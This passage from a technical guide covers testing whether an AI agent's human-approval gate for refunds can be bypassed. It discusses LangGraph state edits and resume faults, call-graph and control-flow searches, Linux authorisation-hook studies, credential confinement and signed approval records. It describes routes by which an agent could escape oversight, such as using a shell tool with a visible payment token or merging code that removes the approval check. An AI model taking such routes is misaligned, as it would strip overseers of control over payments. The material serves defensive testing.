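        assert path is None, path

assert_safe_starts(new_pairs, reachable(old_pairs, ("start", False)))
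```

Here `reachable` is the same search without a target, and `add_approval_state` builds both graphs of pairs. The test fails and prints check (none), pay (none). It doesn't raise a false alarm for a run that crashes at check in the new version, because that run already has an approval. If runs from several old versions are still waiting, the team has to repeat the test for each version, let the old runs finish before it deploys, or send them all back to start.

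### Interfaces that start a run in the middle

The features developers need to repair and repeat runs also let a run begin somewhere other than the start. LangGraph saves each run's state in checkpoints, and callers can continue from them in several ways.

| Interface | Where the run continues |
|---|---|
| State edit with `as_node` | At the successors of any node the caller names |
| Run request with `goto` | At any node the caller names |
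| Replay from a checkpoint | At the step that followed the checkpoint |
| Fork from a checkpoint | At the step that followed it, with data the caller has changed |

LangChain's *Use time-travel* lists skipping nodes among the uses of `as_node`, which makes LangGraph treat a node as if it had already run. In the shop, a single call can set "approved" to true and attribute the change to the review node. The run then continues to the pay node, although nobody has seen the refund.

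The same edit is possible over a network. The request described in LangChain's *Update Thread State* includes the new values, a checkpoint and `as_node`. According to LangChain's *Create Background Run*, a request to start a run can include a command with a `goto` field. LangChain's guide to graphs says callers should only use such commands to resume a paused run, so a tester should send a request with `goto` set to `pay` and check what the server does.

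Replaying a run from a checkpoint skips the steps before it and reruns those after it, including their pauses and their calls to other services. A replay from before the review therefore pauses for review again, but a replay from between review and pay repeats the payment on the old approval. If the caller forks the run instead, they can change the amount before resuming. LangChain describes the same procedure for its server, where a client fetches the history of a run, picks a checkpoint, edits the state and resumes.

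Each of these interfaces adds start nodes to the test. A state edit that names review adds the pairs (draft, none) and (pay, none), and the search fails because pay is now a start node. Changing the edges cannot fix this, so the team has to disable the interface, restrict who can call it, or rely on the executor to refuse. If the agent process can call the interface, the path claim is false.

In Strands Agents' *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern*, a run starts at every node without an incoming edge unless the developer names the starting nodes. Under that default, deleting the last edge into pay would make the payment step an entry point. CloudWeGo's *Eino* documents a function that can change the saved state just before an interrupted step runs again. A tester should count that function as a step that writes to the proposal.

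### Code that runs before the pause

A graph with the right nodes and edges still doesn't show what happens inside a node. In LangGraph, a function called `interrupt()` pauses a run inside a node and waits for a person's answer. Suppose the developer wants the reviewer to see the payment provider's reference number, and writes the review step like this (bug D):

```python
def review(state):
    refund = provider.create_refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
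    answer = interrupt({"amount": state["amount"], "reference": refund.id})
    return {"approved": answer}
```

The first line of the review node pays the customer €240 before the reviewer has seen anything, and it pays again when the reviewer answers. LangChain explains that a resumed node restarts from its beginning, and that `interrupt()` then returns the answer instead of pausing. If the provider doesn't recognise duplicates, the customer receives €480 when the reviewer rejects the payment and €720 when the reviewer approves it, because the pay step then adds its own €240. Every graph test still passes, because the graph shows review only as a single node that looks harmless.

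The gate can fail inside the node in other ways. LangGraph pauses a run by raising an exception, which is how Python programs signal errors. If the developer wraps the call that pauses the run in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and the run never pauses. If the handler also treats any error as "no objection", it would approve every refund.

A node that asks two questions has a different weakness, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose the review step asks whether to waive a return fee, but only if the customer hasn't paid it yet, and then asks whether to approve the refund. The reviewer says yes to the waiver. If the customer pays the fee before the node restarts, the node skips the first question, and LangGraph uses the stored yes to approve the refund.

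LangChain also describes placing the pause inside a tool, so that the tool requests approval wherever the agent calls it. This is convenient, but it puts the approval and the action in the same node, where the graph test can't separate them. For teams that keep approvals in an external system, LangChain advises treating the answer that resumes the run only as a sign that the operator has returned. The program must then look up the decision in that system, so the edge that leaves the pause isn't the approved edge.

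To avoid most of these faults, the review node should read the proposal, call `interrupt()` exactly once outside any error handler, and return the answer. Preparatory work belongs in an earlier node and the guarded action in a later one. LangChain also allows actions after the pause in the same node, but the graph test needs an edge between the approval and the action.

Some developers find the split tedious. In another forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, one team called it "ceremony forced by the runtime" and asked for a supported way to tell whether a node is resuming. They had found an internal flag but considered it unsuitable for their product because it also becomes true when LangGraph retries a failed node.

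The test for the rule replaces the payment provider with a stand-in that records calls and pays nothing. It follows a recipe in LangChain's *Test* that uses `as_node` to begin just before the step of interest:

```python
def test_review_has_no_outside_effects():
    provider = RecordingProvider()
    graph = build_graph(provider).compile(checkpointer=InMemorySaver())
    config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "1"}}
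    graph.update_state(config, {"order": 5120, "amount": "240.00"},
                       as_node="check")
    paused = graph.invoke(None, config)             # runs review up to its pause
    assert paused["__interrupt__"] and provider.calls == []
    graph.invoke(Command(resume=False), config, interrupt_after="review")
    assert provider.calls == []
```

The first assertion fails if the graph has bug D or an error handler that suppresses the pause. The second catches calls that the node makes after a rejection. The test can't call the node function directly, because that bypasses the checkpoints the pause depends on. The stand-in records only calls to the payment provider, so it's worth also blocking network access during the test in case the node calls another service.

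### Agentproof and its results

*Agentproof*, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, extracts graphs from four frameworks. LangGraph already stores nodes and edges. CrewAI stores a list of tasks, AutoGen an order in which agents speak, and Google's Agent Development Kit a tree of agents that run in sequence, in parallel or in loops. The extractors translate all of these into one kind of graph, on which the tool runs six structural checks:

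1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every reachable node can reach an exit.
3. No node other than an exit is a dead end.
4. Every edge out of a router has the label "conditional".
5. The graph contains a human node.
6. Every tool node declares its tools.

Xavier and colleagues tried the checks on 18 workflows they had written, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two contained dead ends, one could never finish, one had a router with the wrong kind of edge, and one had a tool node that declared no tools. In one of the dead ends, an email agent drafted replies to normal-priority messages and then stopped, because no edge led to the send step.

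The fifth check found no human gate in ten of the 18 workflows. This count excludes workflows that have a human node but also a route around it, and includes workflows that may not need a gate. Xavier and colleagues report one false positive for this check and a precision of 0.75, excluding "arguable" findings. That implies three clear faults and six arguable ones.

None of these numbers measures how common such faults are in practice. The workflows deliberately include known mistakes, and Xavier and colleagues say the rates measure detection on their own benchmark. They plan a larger study of public repositories. Chen and colleagues' faulty workflows come from real projects, but a collection of faults doesn't show what share of workflows have them.

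The extractors passed 27 tests: 5 for LangGraph, 7 each for CrewAI and AutoGen, and 8 for Google's kit. They found every node and edge and reported none that didn't exist. But the tests used stubs, small stand-ins for real framework objects, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how well the extractors handle the variety of real code. They also have a second extractor that reads source code, and suggest comparing its results with those of the first extractors on the same workflows.

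Labels were less reliable than nodes and edges. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human node by the word "human" in its name. The refund agent's review node would therefore count as a call to a language model, while a step named `human_readable_summary` would count as a gate. Gutowska's IBM tutorial, *Oversee a prior art search AI agent with human-in-the-loop*, shows the difficulty with two versions of a patent-search agent. One version has a node called `human_in_the_loop`. In the other, a setting supplied at compile time makes the graph pause before the assistant node, so a person steps in although no node has "human" in its name.

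Xavier and colleagues want their next release to detect pauses set at compile time. This would find the pause before the assistant node in Gutowska's tutorial. However, LangChain advises against using such pauses for human review and recommends `interrupt()` instead, which the new method would miss unless it also searched the code inside nodes. Xavier and colleagues consider explicit labels by developers the most reliable method. A team testing its own gate needs only a short list of gate nodes. Changes to that list, like changes to the extractor, should be reviewed, because anyone who can edit the list can make the test pass.

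Extraction adds almost no time to a graph test. It took less than 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-node LangGraph workflow.

### Comparing the graph with recorded runs

Real runs provide a check on the extractor that doesn't depend on what developers declared. The program logs each step as it finishes, and the build fails if a run made a move that the extracted graph doesn't contain:

```python
def unknown_moves(graph, starts, traces):
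    allowed = {(None, s) for s in starts}
    allowed |= {(a, b) for a in graph for b in graph[a]}
    seen = {move for t in traces for move in zip([None] + t, t)}
    return seen - allowed

def test_graph_contains_every_recorded_move():
    traces = load_traces()
    assert traces
    missing = unknown_moves(GRAPH, {"start"}, traces)
    assert not missing, missing
```

Each trace is a list of step names. For the undeclared jump in small refunds, the test prints the move from check to pay. The function pairs the first step of every trace with `None` so that it also checks where the run began. Without this, a run that started directly at pay and logged only that step would contain no moves and would pass.

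LangGraph keeps most of the necessary data. The saved history of a run lists, for each checkpoint, which nodes come next. Its server can also stream a record of each task, but it leaves out the steps of nested graphs unless the caller asks for them. If steps run in parallel, the log should record which step triggered each one, because consecutive log entries may have no edge between them. A run that pauses and resumes should produce one trace, or the part after the pause will look like a new run that started in the middle of the graph.

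The traces should come from production as well as from tests, since crashes, retries and manual repairs rarely occur in a test suite. Each trace should also record the version of the program that produced it. If a team removes an edge on purpose, older traces will still contain it, and comparing them with the new graph would fail the build needlessly. To confirm that the comparison works, the tester can delete an edge from a copy of the graph and check that the test reports it.

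Recorded runs can reveal an edge missing from the tested graph only after a run has used it, and by then the refund may have gone out. They also can't prove that an edge in the graph is absent from the running system, because a permitted move may not have happened yet. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random traces for each of their 18 workflows and compared them with a search of the graphs. The search found an email workflow in which a draft could be sent without human review. None of the ten traces for that workflow took that route.

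## Finding routes to the action outside the workflow graph

Many agents have no workflow graph to search. In these agents, a program sends the conversation to a language model, the model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, and the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs no tool call. Any tool can follow any other, so a graph of the loop would have one node for the model and one for the tools, and searching it would not show whether an action can run without approval.

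In such an agent, the gate usually sits in the dispatcher, the function that receives the model's choice and calls the tool:

```python
def dispatch(name, args):
    if name not in HARMLESS:
        require_approval(name, args)        # raises an error unless approved
    return TOOLS[name](**args)
```

If the refund agent worked this way, the path claim would be that nothing can call the payment provider except through `dispatch`. Calls from outside the graph are also a problem for an agent with a declared graph, because a search of the graph covers only the steps in it and would miss an overnight job elsewhere in the codebase that calls the provider directly.

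A tool that runs shell commands or sends arbitrary web requests doesn't belong on the list of harmless tools, even if the model normally uses it to read files. Such a tool can do anything the agent process can do, including paying a refund.

### Searching for callers that skip the dispatcher

A call graph has a node for each function and an edge from each function to every function it may call. The `find_bypass` function from the earlier tests works on it unchanged, with the dispatcher as the gate and the provider's payment function as the guarded node.

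Suppose a developer writes a job that runs every night and retries failed refunds (bug E). It calls the payment function directly:

```python
CALLS = {"entry": ["handle_message", "retry_failed_refunds"],
         "handle_message": ["dispatch"],
         "dispatch": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"],
         "issue_refund": ["create_refund"],
         "retry_failed_refunds": ["create_refund"],
         "look_up_order": [], "create_refund": []}

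path = find_bypass(CALLS, "entry", {"create_refund"}, {"dispatch"})
```

The search returns a route from entry through retry_failed_refunds to create_refund. The "entry" node is an artificial node that stands for everything outside the program that can start a function, so it needs an edge to every web handler, scheduled job, command and queue reader. If the tester forgets one of these, the search misses every route that begins there. A cautious default is to add an edge from entry to every function that nothing else in the program calls.

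Some programs have far more entry points than their developers intended. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) studied web applications, many of them written in PHP. A visitor can run any file of a PHP application by putting its name in the web address, so each file has to do its own security checks. In an application called DNscript, the developers had protected other pages, but a file that deleted closed bids from the database had no check, so anyone could run it by requesting it directly.

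### Checking the order of statements inside a function

The call graph shows that `dispatch` may call both `require_approval` and the refund tool. It doesn't show in what order, or under what conditions. Suppose the approval service is sometimes slow, and a developer stops the resulting errors like this:

```python
    try:
        require_approval(name, args)
    except TimeoutError:
        log.warning("approval service timed out")
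    return TOOLS[name](**args)
```

Whenever the service times out, the refund goes out without approval. The call-graph search still passes, because every call goes through `dispatch`.

To find this fault, the tester needs a control-flow graph, in which the nodes are the statements of one function and the edges lead to whatever can run next. The graph must include the edge from a failed call to its error handler. As with the approved edge in the workflow graph, the tester has to delete only the edge for a normal return from `require_approval` and check whether the tool call is still reachable. In this case, it is still reachable through the error handler. Checking that `require_approval` dominates the tool call would miss the fault, because the faulty route also runs that line.

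### Authorisation hooks in Linux

Researchers have asked the same questions about programs much larger than the refund agent. The Linux Security Modules framework has hooks throughout the kernel, the core of the operating system. At each hook, a security policy can allow or refuse an operation on a file, network connection or other protected object. Developers placed these hooks by hand. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger looked for operations that a program could reach without passing through a hook.

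They used CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to variable types. Scripts labelled every local variable for a protected object as "unchecked", and labelled a function's parameter as "checked" if the function operated on such an object. Passing a hook changed an object's label from unchecked to checked. CQUAL then followed the labels along the call graph and reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one.

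CQUAL ignored the order of statements inside a function, so the researchers added a control-flow test. It checked that no route went from above the hook to below it without running the hook, or jumped back from below it to above. They handled the few exceptions manually.

A shop can use types as the labels. If the payment function accepts only `ApprovedRefund` objects, and only the approval check creates them, an ordinary type checker flags the nightly job for passing a plain refund. Python doesn't prevent other code from creating an `ApprovedRefund`, so the type check catches honest mistakes but doesn't stop an attacker.

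Zhang and colleagues proved only one fault exploitable, and it was on a route that did include a hook. When a program requested a lock on a file, the kernel looked up the file from a number the program supplied and ran the hook on it. The kernel then passed only the number to a later function, which looked the file up again. Between the two lookups, another thread of the same program could make the number refer to a different file, which the kernel would then lock. The kernel's developers have since fixed this. Paying €2,400.00 on an approval for €240.00 is the same failure, and a search that only checks whether a route includes a hook or approval step would miss it.

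Other errors concerned work the kernel started itself. When a program crashes, the kernel can save the program's memory to a file. The kernel ran a check when it created this file but not when it wrote to it, although every write by an ordinary program requires a check. The shop's nightly job is similar, since developers tend to design the check for outside requests and forget what the system does on its own.

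### Watching which checks run

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) took the opposite approach in a companion study, *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*. They modified the kernel to log each sensitive operation and each authorisation while it ran ordinary programs. They assumed most hooks were in the right place, so they treated an operation as suspicious if it usually followed a check but sometimes didn't.

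This revealed a missing hook in an old version of the call that changes a process's groups. Linux kept several such calls so that older programs would still work. Most of them converted their arguments and called the current version, which contained the hook. This one took a list, which was awkward to convert, so it changed the groups itself and skipped the hook. The standard C library no longer used the call, so the researchers had to write a program in assembly language to show that the fault was real. A shop that keeps an old refund interface for customers who never upgraded should test it too, because it may skip the approval step.

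They also found two ways to change the field that determines which process receives signals about a file. Setting the field directly triggered a specific check, but giving up a lease on the file reset the field to zero without that check. A search for the function named "set owner" would have found only one of the two.

The method can test only code that runs, and one standard benchmark exercised about 20% of the kernel. The file-locking fault would also have been hard to find this way, because normal programs don't swap files between two lookups. But Edwards and colleagues could see which check an operation had received, which is hard to work out from source code. They consider the two methods complementary.

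In the shop, the stand-in for the payment provider can record the call stack each time it receives a refund request, and the test suite fails if `dispatch` is missing from the stack. If the dispatcher queues refunds for another process, that process's call stack won't include `dispatch`, so the program has to pass an identifier with each refund to link it to the `dispatch` call.

### Calls that the analysis cannot resolve

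A call graph is only as complete as the tool's knowledge of what each call can reach. The dispatcher's last line calls `TOOLS[name]`, where `name` is text written by a model. The tool can handle this case by reading the dictionary and adding an edge to every function in it. Three other constructs are harder:

- A callback is a function that one part of a program hands to another to call later. `scheduler.add_job(create_refund)` contains no visible call to the payment function, but the scheduler will make one.
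- Reflection means looking up a function by a name that the program computes as it runs. `getattr(provider, action)` can return the payment function even if its name appears nowhere in the source.
- Generated code doesn't exist when the test runs. If the agent can write a Python script and execute it, no earlier analysis can include that script's calls.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *PeX*, measured how such calls affect a search for missing checks in Linux. The kernel they analysed had 15.8 million lines, about 247,000 functions and more than 115,000 calls made through a pointer instead of by name. The simplest safe assumption, that a pointer may lead to any function of a matching type, gave an average of 81,000 possible targets per call, and the search didn't finish within its 12-hour limit.

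Their own method relies on the fact that the kernel usually keeps such pointers in tables, like the table of operations that each file system provides. It matches the table and field used at each call with the functions that the code stored there. This resolved 92% of the calls to about six targets each, but roughly 9,000 calls could still lead to any function.

Leaving out unresolved calls is much worse. On a smaller kernel configuration, a rival method that analysed each system call separately resolved only 1% of the pointer calls. The search found 6 faults with that method's call graph, against 21 with the more complete one. It also produced fewer warnings with the less complete graph, which a tester might easily take as a sign of safer code.

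Because the shop's program is small, the team can make its test fail on any call the test can't resolve, and can ban reflection and code execution outside a few reviewed files. These rules don't help if the agent needs a tool that runs code, because the protection then has to come from outside the program.

### How many of the warnings are real

The tools in these studies had to infer which operations needed which check, because Linux has no document that lists them. If a check dominated a call to a function, *PeX* treated the function as needing that check, then searched for routes to the function that skipped the check.

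RoleCast had a harder problem because each web application has its own checks. It looked for conditions that controlled whether the code that changed the database ran. Since a failed security check usually ends the request quickly, it kept only conditions with one very short branch. It then grouped pages by likely user role, such as customer or administrator, based on the files they shared. If at least half the pages in a role tested the same variable before changing the database, RoleCast reported the pages that didn't.

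| Study | Program | Reports from the tool | Real faults among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2002) | Four parts of Linux 2.4.9 | 524 errors, or 126 after removal of harmless functions | One proven exploit |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Linux 4.18.5 | 2,088 groups of warnings | 36 reported to developers, who confirmed 14 |
| Son and colleagues | 11 web applications | 20 reports | 13 vulnerabilities and 4 minor unauthorised changes |

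Most of the false alarms came from wrong guesses about what needed protection. In the 2002 study, about three quarters of the errors disappeared once the researchers listed functions that touched protected objects only to count references or initialise memory. RoleCast raised 3 false alarms. It would have raised 34 without grouping into roles, because it would have expected customers' pages to make the same checks as administrators' pages.

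The number of real faults in Linux also depends partly on opinion. Two of the 14 faults that developers confirmed were redundant checks, which are harmless. Developers left 9 of the other reports unfixed because they believed nobody could exploit them. One confirmed fault let a program influence the kernel's random number generator without the administrator privilege that other routes required.

These rates shouldn't discourage a team with one payment function and a written list of guarded actions. Its tool doesn't have to infer which actions are guarded, so most of these false alarms won't occur. Some will still come from routes that the program can never take.

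A team that has inherited a large program without such a list may have to infer the rules from what most of the code does, which can be wrong. If most of the routes to refunds lack an approval, a tool like RoleCast may conclude that refunds don't need one. In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, Near and Jackson avoid relying on the majority by comparing each application with a catalogue of common access-control patterns. In *A Security Policy Oracle*, Srivastava, Bond and colleagues compare several implementations of the same Java library. They found that the standard libraries still lacked some permission checks after 15 years of development.

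### Allowing only the executor to import the payment client

A much simpler test covers most honest mistakes in a small program. The payment client is the library that sends requests to the provider, and code normally has to import it before using it. The test reads every source file and fails if any module other than the executor imports the client:

```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

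def imported_names(file):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (a.name for a in node.names)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            yield from (f"{node.module}.{a.name}" for a in node.names)

def test_only_executor_imports_payments():
    files = [f for folder in ("shop", "jobs", "scripts")
             for f in Path(folder).rglob("*.py")]
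    users = {f.as_posix() for f in files for name in imported_names(f)
             if "payments" in name.split(".")}
    assert users == {"shop/executor.py"}, users
```

With bug E in place, the test prints the nightly job's file as well as the executor's. The last line requires the two sets to be equal, so the test also fails if somebody renames the client and the search no longer finds it. To confirm that the test works, the tester can add a file with a forbidden import and check that the test reports it.

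The nightly job could still import the executor and call its refund function, which would pass this test but skip the dispatcher. The approval check therefore belongs in the only function the executor exposes to the rest of the program. A second rule should stop other modules from importing the client object through the executor.

The test also misses code that calls the provider without using the client. A shell command or a few lines of code using a general web library can send the same request. The test also doesn't cover programs in other repositories or other languages.

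### Credential confinement

The payment provider pays any refund request that has a valid token, whether or not the request came through this code. If the agent process holds the token in an environment variable, and the model has a tool that runs shell commands, the model can send a refund request with one command. This route is not in the call graph and no file has a forbidden import, so every test described so far would pass.

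Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but usually run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. An approval step in such an agent applies only to commands it recognises as needing approval, so the agent keeps the access it needs to act through other commands.

Credential confinement takes that power away by giving the token to the executor alone. Moving the token to another module isn't enough, because code in the same process can usually read the same memory and environment variables. The executor has to run as a separate process under its own account. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest three ways to enforce the separation:

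- **Narrow tokens.** A trusted service issues a short-lived token for one run, one step and one digest, and only the executor receives it.
- **Network rules.** The agent process can't reach the provider's address. A proxy can, and it forwards a request only after it has validated the approval record.
- **Operating-system isolation.** The agent's tools can't read the credential and have no network access to the provider. They can make a single kind of call, which asks the executor to act.

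A deployment can combine these measures, which helps because any one of them can fail. A network rule doesn't stop an agent that can reach another service allowed to call the provider, and keeping the token secret doesn't help if an old configuration file contains a second token with the same rights. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test confinement in their experiments.

### Testing that the provider refuses the agent

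Whether a deployment really confines the credential is a question about accounts, permissions and networks, so the test has to run in the deployed system. From inside the agent's own environment, under the agent's own identity, it attempts the guarded call in a test account at the provider. The attempt must fail:

```python
def test_agent_cannot_pay():                 # the test account starts empty
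    keys = [None, *keys_visible_to("agent")]
    results = {try_refund("agent", new_test_order(), key) for key in keys}
    assert results <= {"forbidden", "unreachable"}, results
    assert try_refund("executor", new_test_order()) == "paid"
    assert count_refunds() == 1
```

`try_refund` sends a raw request to the provider from the named process's environment, without going through the shop's program. `keys_visible_to` collects every credential that the agent's account can read from environment variables, files and the secret store. The list begins with `None`, which stands for the process's normal configuration, so the test makes at least one attempt even if it finds no keys.

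The executor's call helps rule out causes other than permissions for the agent's failed attempts, such as an outage in the provider's test system or a malformed request. The same kind of request must succeed under the executor's identity. Each attempt uses a new order because a provider might reject a repeated refund as a duplicate, which a test could mistake for a denial of permission. The final count comes from the provider's records, in case a request succeeded but its reply was lost.

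A pass in the test account shows nothing about production if the two have different settings, so the same scripts should configure both, with only the keys and account numbers changed. With some providers, the tester can also check production harmlessly by requesting a refund for an order that doesn't exist. If the provider checks permission before it looks up the order, it returns "forbidden" to an identity without refund permission and "not found" to one that has it. The tester should confirm this behaviour in the test account first.

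The agent may also be able to gain the access it lacks by creating new keys, changing the network rules, or deploying a new version of the executor. A coding agent that can merge changes into the executor's repository could remove the approval check, and the normal deployment process would then release the change. The test should try these operations too, again under the agent's identity, and pass only if each one is refused.

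### Other holders of the credential

The refusal test covers the agent, but other people and programs may also be able to pay refunds. The best place to find them is the provider's list of keys and user accounts, because the provider must have a record of every credential it accepts. A code search finds only the callers in code that someone thought to search.

| Holder | How it can bypass the gate | What to do |
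|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Retries or corrects refunds overnight with its own key | Send its refunds through the executor |
| Administrator script | Runs from a laptop with a copied key | Cancel the key and offer an approved command |
| Staff account on the provider's website | A person clicks "refund" there | Remove the permission, or record the exception |
| Deployment system | Supplies the executor's key and can read it | Restrict who can change its scripts |
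| Old interface | Still accepts requests and has its own key | Shut it down or add the check |

Every key on the provider's list needs an owner and a reason to exist. The team can then run the refusal test for each identity that shouldn't be able to pay. If some holders must keep their access, the manager has to narrow the claim from "no refund goes out without approval" to one that may still be true, such as "the agent can't pay a refund without approval."

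Most organisations want to keep one route around the approval step, for emergencies. If the approval service fails, somebody may have to pay urgent refunds without it. The worst way to allow this is with code that skips the check when the service doesn't respond, like the timeout handler in the dispatcher, because the agent can then act without approval too, and anyone who can slow the service down can trigger the bypass.

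A safer arrangement is a separate credential that only named people can retrieve, preferably two of them together. It should have a low spending limit, expire after a few hours, and alert someone other than the requester when it is used. The refusal test should include an attempt to retrieve the credential with the agent's identity, which must fail. The team should also run a drill in the test account where someone retrieves the credential, pays one refund, and confirms that the alert arrives and the credential expires on time.

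## What an approval record must say

Once only the executor can pay refunds, whether approval can be bypassed depends on what the executor accepts as an approval. A field called "approved" fits any refund, and so does a log line reading "Alice approved". "Alice approved order 5120" fits any amount for that order, and "Alice approved €240.00 for order 5120" still fits a payment to the wrong account or a second payment next month. Whoever designs the record should add fields until it fits only the one payment that was approved.

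### The European rule for payments

European payment law already ties approvals to specific payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) covers electronic payments that customers make remotely, such as on a website. Unless an exemption applies, confirming such a payment produces an authentication code. The payment provider must show the customer the amount and the payee and make the code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The provider may accept each code only once.

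The regulation applies to payment providers and their customers, so it doesn't govern how a shop approves its own refunds. It also covers only two fields, but deployments and deletions have other parameters that matter just as much. The European Union is about to replace the directive behind it, but according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

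### The record for the €240.00 refund

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) applies the same idea to any high-risk action by an AI agent. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 12, dated 16 August 2026, comes from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and the IETF lists it as an individual submission, so it is a proposal and not a standard. It is still a useful model because it gives reasons for the record's main fields and discusses what the record can't prove.

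The draft keeps the proposal separate from the record that the approver signs, and the record refers to the proposal by its digest. A shortened record for the refund looks like this:

```json
{
  "action_hash": "sha256:9c41...",
  "audience": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "initiator": "refund-agent",
  "approver": "staff-17",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:77d0...",
  "nonce": "Vt3kQ...",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:12:05Z",
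  "expires_at": "2026-10-05T09:27:05Z",
  "required_approvals": 1
}
```

| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `action_hash` | Digest of the proposal | Paying another amount or another customer |
| `audience` | The system that may act on the approval | Using a test approval in the live system |
| `initiator` | Whoever proposed the refund | Approving one's own proposal |
| `approver` | The account of the person who decided | Approval by somebody without the authority |
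| `policy_hash` | Digest of the refund rules in force | Using an approval from before a rule change |
| `nonce` | Random one-time number | Paying twice on one approval |
| `expires_at` | End of validity | Paying after the facts have changed |
| `required_approvals` | How many people must agree | Treating one of two signatures as enough |

The record must include the target system's address, because the shop's test system may also contain an order 5120, and developers there approve refunds without much thought. The executor has to compare this address with the one in its own configuration rather than one sent with the request, which an attacker could choose to match the record. Version 10 of the draft mentioned this field in its summary but left it out of its example record.

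**Initiator.** The draft forbids the initiator from approving its own action. This gives less protection when the initiator is an agent. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the employee's own order and then approves the proposal. The initiator is `refund-agent` and the approver is the employee, so the approval doesn't break the rule. The record should therefore also identify the person who asked the agent to act, if there is one.

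An approval record must identify the policy version, and a digest is safer than a name like "refund rules, version 7" because somebody can edit the rules and keep the name. If the shop lowers a shift lead's approval limit from €500 to €200, a €240.00 approval that a shift lead gave an hour earlier should no longer count. The executor can detect this because the two versions of the rules have different digests.

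Each approval record needs a one-time number because two refunds can be identical in every field. If a customer returns two €240.00 lamps from the same order, both proposals may have the same digest, and one approval could authorize both. The draft requires the number to contain at least 128 random bits. The number prevents reuse only if the executor also records which approvals it has used.

*The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), a draft from another company, also warns that a digest of the parameters alone can repeat when a program retries. Toraman includes the random number in the digest, which prevents repeats and also makes the parameters harder to guess. If a digest covers only an order number and an amount, anyone who sees it can try likely values until one matches. With 10,000 recent orders and amounts up to €1,000.00, there are a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer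 can try within minutes. Schrock's format keeps the random number outside the proposal, so it doesn't protect the proposal's digest from guessing. For sensitive values, Schrock's draft allows salted hashes, which are digests of the value plus random data.

An approval record must state when the approval expires, to limit the damage if circumstances change while the proposal stays the same. Suppose the reviewer approves the refund on Monday, but the payment provider is down until Thursday. By then the customer has recovered the €240.00 through their card company, so paying the refund would reimburse them twice. The approval in Schrock's example lasts 15 minutes. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, uses five minutes as an example and argues that an approval should not remain usable just because the employee is still logged in.

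**Number of approvals.** When two people must agree, each signs a separate record for the same proposal, so approvals from two failed attempts could be combined. For example, the shift lead approves a €2,400 refund and finance rejects it. A few minutes later, the agent submits the same proposal again, and this time finance approves and the shift lead rejects. Both attempts failed, but there are now valid approvals from two different people. To prevent this, the draft gives every attempt its own random number, which all records of that attempt must share. The executor, or a component it trusts, chooses this number so that the service that collects the approvals can't reuse an old one.

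Some designs let the user approve a range of actions in advance. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign limits on what an agent may do, and for how long, before the agent starts. That record can show that a €240.00 refund was within the limits, but not that anyone looked at it. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais) recommends that records distinguish actions a person freshly confirmed from those taken under an earlier policy, since calling both "human-approved" hides the difference.

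### Canonical form

A digest depends on the exact bytes of its input, and the same data can be written in many ways in JSON, the text format these records use. Spacing and field order don't affect the meaning, but they change the digest. If the approval service and the executor write the same refund differently, the executor will refuse a valid approval.

The solution is a canonical form, a set of rules that gives each piece of data exactly one spelling. Both sides convert the proposal to this form before they compute the digest:

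```python
import hashlib, json

def canonical(obj):
    return json.dumps(obj, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":")).encode()

def digest(data):
    return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

a = '{"order": "5120", "amount": "240.00"}'
b = '{"amount":"240.00","order":"5120"}'
assert digest(a.encode()) != digest(b.encode())
assert digest(canonical(json.loads(a))) == digest(canonical(json.loads(b)))
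```

This function is good enough if one Python program does all the work. For programs in different languages, the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* specifies the order of fields and the format of every value, and both Schrock and Toraman use it. Python's own output differs from JCS. For example, Python writes 240.0 where JCS writes 240, and it replaces é with an escape code. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists number formatting and the sort order of unusual characters among four recurring bugs in implementations. Writing amounts as text, such as "240.00", avoids the number problem. Schrock's example does this, and the draft rejects any number that isn't an integer or is larger than 2^53 − 1.

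A repeated field is more dangerous because some JSON readers keep the first of two fields called "amount" and others keep the last. If the text contains "240.00" and then "2400.00", the reviewer's screen may show the first amount while the executor pays the second. A digest of the original text would match on both sides. The draft therefore requires programs to reject any JSON with duplicate field names.

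Normalising too much causes the opposite fault, in which different actions get the same digest. Suppose some amounts arrive with thousands separators, as in "2,400.00" or the German "2.400,00", and a developer removes all dots and commas before computing the digest to make the spellings agree. "240.00" and "24000" then have the same digest, so an approval for €240.00 also covers €24,000. Joining the values without field names has a similar effect. Order 5120 with €240.00 and order 51202 with €40.00 both become "5120240.00".

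A canonical form should remove only those differences that the executor also ignores. The main test changes each field in turn and requires a different digest:

```python
REFUND = build_proposal(order="5120")
OTHER = {"order": "5121", "payee": "card-7731-4403",
         "amount": "24000", "currency": "USD"}

def test_every_field_changes_the_digest():
    assert OTHER.keys() == REFUND.keys()
    for field, value in OTHER.items():
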